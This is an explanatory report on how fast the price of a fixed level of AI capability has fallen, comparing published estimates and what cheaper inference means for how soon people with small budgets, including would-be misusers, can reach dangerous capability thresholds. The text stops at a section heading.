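# Falling AI inference prices, capability at a fixed cost, and access for misuse

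## Measuring AI capability at a given price

Inference is running a trained AI model to get answers from it. Companies that sell inference charge by the amount of text their models read and write, so any given level of AI performance has a price. Once a model has reached that level, the price falls quickly, by a factor of about thirteen a year according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI (2026). This makes the performance of last year's best systems affordable for schools and small firms, but also for fraudsters and people planning attacks.

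Developers and governments judge danger partly by capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which a developer or government has called for extra safeguards. A model might cross a threshold in a test that costs thousands of dollars per attempt, or in one that costs pennies. Far more people could use the ability if it costs pennies.

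### What buyers pay for

Providers bill in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. List prices are per million tokens, and output (what the model writes) costs several times as much as input (what it reads). In November 2026, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, from its rival Anthropic, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The two companies' cheapest current models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both cost one-eightieth as much for prompts of ordinary length, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

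Input that the model has already processed is cheaper still, because the provider can store, or "cache", the result. On Anthropic's rate card, Claude Mythos 5.1 costs $10 per million fresh input tokens, $0.25 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The discount matters most for agents, models that work through a job in many steps by running commands and reading the results, because they have to take in the whole history of the job again at each step.

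Reasoning models add a further cost because they write out long reasoning before they answer. The buyer pays for this reasoning at the output rate, usually without seeing it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined a set of such runs and found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated text. Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do.

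Buyers can access a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) expect open-weight models to sell for little more than the cost of the hardware, since any host can offer them. The developer also cannot cut off someone who misuses a downloaded copy. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

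A common way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks might be competition mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, as described in its *Benchmarking Methodology*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index in October 2026, three points behind the best closed model. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by early November. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

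### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

A list price is the price of a token, and nobody wants tokens for their own sake. What a user pays to get something done is

cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

and the number of tokens varies between models far more than one might expect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave the same competition problem about lottery odds to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at $14 per million output tokens, and to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at $3. Both got it right. The question itself was short enough to ignore, so the sums are:

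- GPT-5.2: 1,023 tokens × $14 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.4 cents
- Gemini 3 Flash: 12,335 tokens × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.7 cents

The model with the much cheaper tokens cost about two and a half times as much, nearly all of it for reasoning that the user had no need to read. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine benchmarks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. The May 2026 revision, which used twelve benchmarks, raised the share to 32%. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern with open-weight models, which used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones and so sometimes cost more per question.

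The cost of using a single model can vary widely even at one list price. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort was unnecessary. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at the second-highest setting. Part of the increase came from longer working, and part from the agent taking 28 steps instead of 15 and rereading the history at each step. The largest cost difference in the study was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna took about four times as many steps with reasoning off as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

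The same arithmetic applies over time. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which token prices fall tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times more inference. The best available result then costs ten times as much as before.

Failed attempts cost money too. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for them by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which gives the average amount spent per success over many attempts. A $1 attempt that succeeds one time in ten costs $10 per success, while a $4 attempt that succeeds half the time costs $8. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost per success is infinite, however cheap each attempt is.

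### One set of results, three readings

Capability, then, depends on how much the user can spend and on the date. Write S(b, t) for the best score that b dollars per task could buy at date t. There are three ways to read it:

- Hold the score fixed and find the smallest b that reaches it. This is the price of a given capability, and it normally falls.
- Hold b fixed and follow the score. This is fixed-cost capability, the best performance obtainable for a stated sum at a given date, and it normally rises.
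- Put no limit on b. This is peak capability, the best performance that any available model reaches when spending is not an obstacle.

An invented example has three models and two dates a year apart. Alder and Birch are on sale at the first date, and all three models, including Cedar, are on sale at the second. Users can run Cedar at low or high effort. For simplicity, each model has one price for all tokens, and prices do not change after launch.

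| Model | On sale from | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Year 1 | $2 | 200,000 | $0.40 | 20% |
| Birch | Year 1 | $20 | 2 million | $40 | 60% |
| Cedar, low effort | Year 2 | $4 | 1 million | $4 | 65% |
| Cedar, high effort | Year 2 | $4 | 50 million | $200 | 80% |

With one attempt per task, three budgets give these best scores:

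| Budget per task | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 20% |
| $10 | 20% | 65% |
| $100 | 60% | 65% |
| No limit | 60% | 80% |

Within one year, the price of a score of at least 60% fell tenfold, from $40 to $4. The best score available for $10 per task more than tripled, while the best score for $1 did not improve. The peak score rose by 20 points, and the cost of reaching it rose from $40 to $200. A forecaster who had seen only one of these changes could easily misjudge the others. The access delay is the time between a capability's first appearance at any price and the date it costs less than a stated budget. For the 60% level and a budget of $10, it was one year.

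The price-performance frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score. In year 1, Alder and Birch are both on it. In year 2, Birch drops out even though its price hasn't changed, because Cedar at low effort costs less and scores higher. The frontier then runs from Alder through Cedar's two effort settings. (Researchers commonly count each effort setting as a separate model.) Real prices behave in much the same way. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted token prices fell entirely because more capable models arrived, while the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly.

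In practice, models with identical list prices can also be at different distances from the frontier. In November 2026, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all had list prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts. On the Artificial Analysis chart that Willison reproduced, Ember at its top setting scored about 36 at $0.14 per task. Haiku scored about 34.5 at $0.25 per task, which put it well off the frontier.

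Retries complicate the comparison, since $10 pays for 25 attempts with Alder. If every attempt at every task had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 99.6% of the time, and Alder would have the lowest cost per success in the table, at $2. But if Alder always solves the same fifth of the tasks and always fails the rest, 25 attempts still score 20%. The average score for a single attempt is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to calculate cost per success for each problem, as Erol and colleagues do. Retrying also helps only users who can tell which attempt worked.

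Spending more on a single run does not always help either. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at the next higher setting, a difference small enough to be due to chance. S(b, t) still cannot fall as the budget b grows, because the user does not have to spend all of it, but it can fall over time if a provider raises a price or withdraws a model.

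### Token budgets and dollar budgets

People who test agents need to limit how long each attempt runs, and they can set the limit in tokens or in money. A token budget caps the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. It is easy to enforce and stays the same when prices change. But users, including those who intend misuse, have a fixed amount of money to spend, and the number of tokens it buys can change considerably.

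The cost of a given number of tokens depends most on the model. At November 2026 list prices, 10 million output tokens cost $400 from GPT-6.2 Astra and $5 from GPT-6 Luna. The cost also depends on the mix of token types. In the coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) priced for the model Kimi K3 at low effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the spending, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and more than half the spending. Models also split text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B split the same text into about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models did, which is partly why it cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite a lower list price.

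Prices also change. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10, with both prices set to double on December 1, 2026. A limit of 10 million tokens allows the same amount of work before and after that date, but a limit of $10 allows only half as much afterward. A chart that compares successive models at one token budget therefore shows how much they can do with a given amount of text, but not how much they can do for a given amount of money, unless the testers also publish the cost by type of token.

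Some tests set spending limits in dollars. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks systems on abstract puzzles, excludes any that cost $10,000 or more to run. Entrants in the associated contest had $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

### Thresholds and the people who can afford them

ARC Prize's puzzles also provide a real example of a score that very few people could afford at first. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on an earlier version of the test, at an estimated $4,500 per task. Even in its low-compute mode, o3 cost $27 per task, compared with about $5 for a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, according to figures that Willison quotes.

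If the puzzles had tested a dangerous skill with a threshold at 85%, o3 would have crossed it at a price that only governments, large companies and perhaps a few rich criminal groups could afford, and everyone else would have had to wait for some or all of the following year. Such delays might be longer for harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a hypothetical job that AI can first do for $50,000. At the fastest price decline in the article, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

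The wait protects less when the misuser needs fewer successes. The philosopher Toby Ord expects growing reliance on heavy inference to give richer users better AI. But in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he also points out that someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, does not have to run a model at scale, and that more models become good enough when users can pay for more inference. In the invented example, a fraud scheme that needs 10,000 attempts at the 60% level costs $400,000 in year 1 and $40,000 in year 2, so it may well be unprofitable until the price falls. A person who needs a single attempt pays $40 in year 1 and has little reason to wait.

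## How fast the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen

How long people on small budgets have to wait for a capability depends on how fast its price falls. Researchers have published estimates ranging from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year. They are so far apart mainly because they describe different prices. The 7% is the drop in the list prices of models already on sale. The 900 is for the cheapest way to match one particular model on science questions during seven months of 2024. For someone who wants a given ability as cheaply as possible, the better estimates lie between about 5 and 13 times a year, with a good deal of uncertainty around each. (A fall of 10 times a year means that something costing $100 now costs $10 a year from now.)

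### The cheapest token that reaches a given score

Epoch AI published the best-known early estimate in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. Epoch took a score that a well-known model had reached on a benchmark, then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier qualifying model. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gave the factor by which the price fell each year. Prices were per million tokens, with three input tokens counted for every output token.

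One of the targets was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. These are the models that set a new low price for it:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
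| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, while the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months, and the price then hardly moved for seven months. The target score was also low, since Epoch AI put GPT-4's score at 33% on a test where guessing among four options gets 25%.

Across six benchmarks and a range of target scores, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where the price went from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where it went from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Both series end with the same small model, Microsoft's Phi 4. The GPQA Diamond series contains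 only four models, the fewest to which Epoch AI would fit a line. Its price actually fell about 60-fold, and the 900-fold yearly rate is that pace extended for another five months.

### What a whole test costs

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of that analysis because they generate so many tokens that comparing token prices would make them look cheaper than they are. By 2025 this excluded most of the best systems. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by pricing a complete run of each benchmark, including the reasoning tokens. They collected the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's test runs. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

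They then estimated this regression:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

t is the date in years. β₁ is the extra cost of a better score at a given time, and β₂ is the change in cost over time among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)). It rises faster as scores approach 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it partly because scores cannot go above 100%, however much inference a model uses.

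For their main results they kept only models that were on the price-performance frontier at the time:

| Benchmark | Prices in sample | Fall per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 13 | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The intervals are wide, and compounding widens them. Over two years, the GPQA interval implies a fall of between 6-fold and 133-fold. On software repairs, the lower end of 0.7 corresponds to a price rise of nearly 50% a year, so we cannot conclude from those 13 prices that the cost fell at all. This is unfortunate because software repair is the only one of the three tests in which a model works as an agent, and agents matter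 most for cyberattacks.

They also left out some price increases, which mostly happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but a buyer who still wanted the model would have had to pay the higher price, so the result slightly overstates how fast prices fell for buyers.

Prices have fallen at very different rates for different scores, which a single regression can't show. Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into bands by GPQA score and fitted a separate trend to each. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band, but only 1.7 in the lowest. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped too abruptly for any steady rate to fit well. They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of techniques such as distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one. Another likely reason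 is that low scores were already cheap when their data began, which left less room for prices to fall. A month earlier, Claude 3 Haiku had matched GPT-4's GPQA score at $0.50 per million tokens.

Erol and colleagues include failed attempts in their cost per success, which also fell at very different rates on different tests. By the figures that Gundlach and colleagues quote, it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and by a factor of 3.23 a year on AIME 2024. AIME is harder and got cheaper more slowly, whereas on GPQA the highest scores got cheaper fastest, so neither pattern should be treated as a general rule about difficulty.

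### Fast at first, then slower

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a larger study, Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and it gives prices per question instead of per token. For each score and date, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. They estimate that the price of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of about 13 in a year (to 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, of its starting value).

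The rates vary less by subject than in the earlier studies. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) write that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics.

The rate varies much more over the life of a single capability. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop per year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, equivalent to a 4.7-fold drop per year. Roodman and Bye think developers may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

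An average over old and new capabilities understates how quickly a new one becomes cheap, which matters a lot for access. Suppose a job costs $1,000 when a model can first do it, and the rate of price decline slows steadily (on a logarithmic scale) from 75 times a year to 4.7 times a year over the first two years. The price would be about $27 after one year and $3 after two. At a constant rate of 13 times a year, it would instead be about $77 and $6.

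Individual benchmarks can depart from this curve. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes the report's results for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The cost changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A forecast based on the average rate would have missed both the flat period and the sudden drop.

Roodman and Bye also estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. The comparison is rough because, according to TechSpot, the computing data stop in 2001, the electricity data stop in 1973, and Epoch AI had to estimate the AI prices from before 2023.

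The most repeated example is a 725-fold price drop from o3, though the starting model was probably o3-mini. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025, that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for $0.0004 a question a little under 18 months later. TechSpot and the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, both repeat the claim about o3. But OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on that date, and released the full o3 in April. Zhu's price records also show o3-mini entering the market in February 2025. If the mistake is in the date rather than the model, the drop took only about 15 months.

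In either case, the 725-fold drop in 18 months is a poor guide to the typical fall. It is equivalent to about 80-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen 47-fold in those 18 months.

### Average prices across the market

The estimates so far track the cheapest model at a given capability level. Zhu instead built a price index for the whole market in text and code inference, much as a statistical agency might for computers. The index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses 21,024 list prices.

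Zhu first used the matched-model method, which compares each model's price with its own price in the previous month. By this measure, the natural logarithm of the price fell by 0.07 a year. Raising e to the power of 0.07 gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, 1.07, so models that stayed on sale got only 7% cheaper each year.

To take account of quality, Zhu fitted a single capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and then estimated

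log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects give the change in price at constant capability, which economists call a hedonic index. The index fell by 0.51 natural log units a year, a factor of 1.7, or 40% (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%).

These figures date from November 2026 and replace larger ones that Zhu had published in August:

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 revision |
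|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 0.10 (1.1 times a year) | 0.07 (1.07 times a year) |
| Adjusted for quality | 0.73 (2.1 times a year) | 0.51 (1.7 times a year) |
| Slowdown without suspect benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.51, depending on method |
| Price per completed task | Stopped falling | No conclusion possible |

Most of the change in the headline rate comes from dropping August 2026, so the series now ends in July. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones, and the two sources listed largely different models. The index fell steeply in August, but the median price change among the 203 models priced in both months was zero, so the fall was an artifact of the switch in sources.

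The revised decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano were added to the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Contamination may have distorted Zhu's estimate of how fast prices fell. It happens when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores better than it should. Ten benchmarks link the capability scale across the years. Zhu could test nine, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way that is consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it could cut the measured fall in prices by more than half. With capability scores taken at face value, the rate of decline went from 0.89 to 0.38 a year in natural log units, or from 2.4 times to 1.5 times a year.

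The rate can change even when the ranking does not, because the index depends on how far apart the models are. The index treats a better model at the same price as a price cut equal to the improvement multiplied by β, the going price of extra capability. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much when capability was measured with all ten benchmarks, but only 1.6 times as much without the suspect six. The models on sale improved by about one standard deviation a year in both cases, but without the six, that improvement counted as a price cut only half as large in logarithms.

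This effect is less certain than the August version made it look. Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scores in three ways. Two gave slowdowns of 0.40 and 0.51, while the third, which Zhu had committed to in advance, gave 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

Zhu has also withdrawn the claim that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used up the savings. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all the earlier months. In the revision, the central estimates range from a fall of 44% a year to more than a doubling, depending on the method and the months. Every interval is consistent with no change. The data also contain only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they are not evidence against the factor of 13.

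An earlier official estimate, made for the OECD, is close to Zhu's. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) compiled quality-adjusted prices in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. Zhu reports that their overall index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 per year. The index covers more kinds of AI than text and code.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Period | What has a price | Fall per year |
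|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (March 2025) | 2021 to early 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a given score | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| André and colleagues | March 2023 to January 2025 | AI models of several kinds, adjusted for quality | 2.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run on a frontier model | 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A question, by the cheapest route to a given score | 13 times |
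| Zhu, unchanged models | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token | 1.07 times |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token | 1.7 times |

Some researchers price tokens and others price tasks, but this common explanation for gaps between estimates cannot account for the whole table. Gundlach and colleagues name it as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025, and it probably does explain part of that gap. When Epoch AI recalculated six of its own trends by the cost of running the test, the largest change was from 400 times a year to 200. However, Emberson and Roodman's price per question fell far faster than Zhu's price per token. Newer models do not have to use more tokens for old work, because a buyer who only wants last year's score can turn the reasoning down.

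The choice of models seems to matter more. If a developer launches a model that reaches an old score for a tenth of the previous price, Emberson and Roodman's price for that score immediately drops tenfold. The new model has less effect on Zhu's main index, where it is one of hundreds of listings, most still at their old prices. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they added models that were off the frontier. The yearly fall shrank from 5.3 times to 3.8 times on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7 times to 7.0 times on AIME.

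Zhu's data weakly suggest that buyers do switch to better-value models. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell by a factor of 7 a year, or 22 when Zhu weighted each model by the number of tokens bought. Both rates are in the same range as the estimates for the cheapest models. But the sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, and the intervals are wide.

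The rate of decline also depends on how high the target score is. Zhu tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI does. At the level of the median model in January 2025, the price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. At the threshold for the top quarter of models, it fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. Median-level models were already cheap by January 2025, so their steepest price drops had probably already happened. That would fit both the slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found and the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' top and bottom bands.

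It is less clear how the period studied affects the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their estimate is lower partly because their data begin in April 2024, after the market's unusually fast first years. But when Epoch AI dropped all prices from before January 2024, its median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to a factor of 200. Both findings can hold only if prices fell very fast in 2024 and more slowly afterwards. Zhu's data, which are flat for the first half of 2026, would fit that pattern, but FrontierMath costs then fell sharply. Roodman and Bye believe, on what they call coarser evidence, that the factor of 13 roughly holds back to November 2021. It seems safest to assume that the rate of decline has no clear trend.

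Contamination probably makes the estimated price declines too large for the cheapest models. A small new model that saw some of the questions in training can reach the target score without having the target ability, so the price appears to fall further than it did. Epoch AI acknowledged this risk in 2025. The slowdown Zhu found does not automatically apply to the other studies, because it comes from the estimated price of extra capability, which they do not use in the same way.

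Distillation raises a similar worry, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general, as Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* A cheap model that matches last year's best model on exam questions may well fail at a long, messy job that last year's best could do. For dangerous work of that kind, the access delay could be longer than benchmark prices imply.

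The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast the price falls. If a capability has to become a hundred times cheaper before a particular group can afford it, say from $5,000 to $50, the delay is nine years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. It is just under three years if the price falls fivefold a year, and about 22 months if it falls 13-fold a year. If the price starts by falling 75-fold a year and the decline slows as in the $1,000 example, the delay is about 16 months.

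Despite their problems with benchmarks, studies of the cheapest models are more relevant to threshold forecasts than Zhu's index is, because a person planning a crime can pick whichever model is cheapest and has no reason to care about the average listing. Zhu's index is better suited to a statistical agency tracking prices in general. For a capability that has only just appeared, the fast early rate of decline is probably a better guide than the average rate.

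### Hardware, algorithms and profit margins

Whether prices keep falling like this depends partly on why they have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into the effects of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and thinner profit margins.

Since they expect open-weight models to sell for little more than the cost of running them, they treat the fall in open-weight prices as purely technical. They attribute any faster fall in closed-model prices to shrinking margins. They then remove the effect of hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

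Using their rates for all frontier models in place of closed ones alone, the arithmetic comes out roughly as follows:

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Hardware | Algorithms | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. The algorithms factor is about 3 on both benchmarks, and this agreement is the main appeal of the result. Almost all of the difference between the two benchmarks appears in the margins column. The total for software repairs is not split into these factors because nearly all the models in that sample were closed.

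The method needs several assumptions, and some are shakier than others:

- *Open-weight hosts earn thin and stable margins.* If they cut their margins during the period, or began to sell at a loss, the split counts the savings as better algorithms.
- *Open and closed models improve technically at the same pace.* Gundlach and colleagues argue that open models follow the leaders with a lag of a few months to a year, so the trends should be similar. If closed developers made faster technical progress, it would look like a fall in margins.
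- *Hardware savings reach buyers in full.* The 30% is a general trend for AI chips. The source that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it is entitled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would be a factor of 1.3 and not 1.43. With 1.3, the figure for algorithms rises to about 3.6.

"Algorithms" is also a broad label for whatever the other two factors don't explain. It includes better training data, distillation, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Any error in the estimates of those two factors is counted there too.

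The statistical uncertainty is at least as large a problem. The 90% interval for algorithms is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, the intervals for all frontier models and for open-weight ones overlap almost completely, so margins may have contributed nothing. The result also depends heavily on leaving out models that were off the frontier. With every open-weight model included, the GPQA price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone should have delivered. Many developers were probably aiming at something other than a cheap GPQA score, such as speed, since the figure would otherwise imply that algorithms got worse.

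Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside experiment on energy efficiency as support, which found a 3.1-fold gain after controlling for hardware. But that gain seems to cover the whole period from 2023 to 2025, so the annual gain would be only about 1.8-fold, closer to their figure for the lowest GPQA band than to their figure for algorithms.

Other sources offer little evidence on margins. Epoch AI considered them in 2025 and found no clear sign that they explained the drop in price. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr raised the related objection that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the drop may be due to subsidy rather than progress.

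Forecasts need to account for margins and subsidies because shrinking margins and growing subsidies cannot lower prices forever. If margins accounted for a factor of 2.5 in the AIME price decline, that part would eventually end, and hardware and algorithms alone would lower prices 4.7-fold a year. This is also roughly the rate for people who run open-weight models on rented chips, since they pay no margin to a developer.

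The technical part may have its own limit. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some number of parameters is too small to be a strong general-purpose agent, however much its developer distills it. Nobody has established what that number is or how close today's cheapest models are to it.

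## How fast capability has grown at a fixed budget

The records behind the price estimates also show how much the best score for a given sum has improved. On tests of mathematics and software repair, that score has risen nearly as fast as the best score at any price. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, about half of the improvement coincided with higher spending. Researchers disagree about agents on long jobs, and the answer depends largely on whether "a fixed budget" means a fixed sum of money or a fixed share of what a person would charge for the work.

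### Benchmark progress at constant cost

Gundlach and colleagues fitted two regressions to their records of benchmark runs. The first contains only the date:

logit(score) = α + β × t

The second adds the cost of the run:

logit(score) = α + β′ × t + γ × log(cost)

β is the yearly rise in scores as it happened, including any part that came from running more expensive models. β′ is the yearly rise among runs that cost the same. The gap between the two shows how much of the progress went along with higher spending.

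| Benchmark | Models | Observations | β (date only) | β′ (cost held constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
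| AIME | Record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

On GPQA Diamond, a one-year rise of 1.30 in log-odds takes a score from 50% to 79%, while a rise of 0.68 takes it to 66%. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under several price ceilings and found that progress on GPQA had leveled off for the cheaper runs.

The record-setters are the models that had the highest score when they appeared. There are only seven on GPQA and five on AIME, too few to tell us much about the effect of cost. On GPQA, adjusting for cost makes no difference to their trend, but the date alone accounts for 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. On AIME, they improve faster after the adjustment, which taken literally would mean that spending more lowers the score.

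The effect of cost is smaller on the other two tests. Gundlach and colleagues report that record scores rose 12% faster than scores at constant cost on software repairs, and 14% faster on mathematics. These figures compare the unadjusted trend for record-setting models with the cost-adjusted trend for models on the price-performance frontier. Among models on that frontier alone, adjusting for cost cuts the trend by 19% on software repairs and 15% on mathematics, compared with 48% on GPQA. The software figure comes from 13 observations and could easily be due to chance.

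The effect of money can also be expressed as a delay. On AIME, Gundlach and colleagues found that a $0.10 model matched the score a $1 model had reached about three months earlier. Their regressions imply a longer delay. The price coefficients only make sense with base-10 logarithms, and on that reading spending ten times as much is equivalent to about eight months of constant-cost progress on AIME and ten months on GPQA. I expect the three-month figure to be closer to what a careful buyer faces, because it follows the best model under each price ceiling, whereas the regressions average over the whole frontier.

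Almost anyone could also afford either budget, since each covers the whole test rather than one question. The delay gives some indication of how fast cheap models improve, but someone seeking to misuse a model could pay $1 for the exam instead of waiting for the price to fall to $0.10. Gundlach and colleagues also found that open-weight models supplied much of the low- and mid-priced part of the GPQA frontier, while closed models had most of the highest scores. Developers therefore can't control much of the capability that a small budget buys.

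The regressions can't show that spending caused the higher scores, because models that cost more to run are often also larger or better trained, and the cost term also captures the effects of those advantages. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding scores depended less on spending because they benefited more from reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. Ord, however, argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for.

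### Records cost more each year

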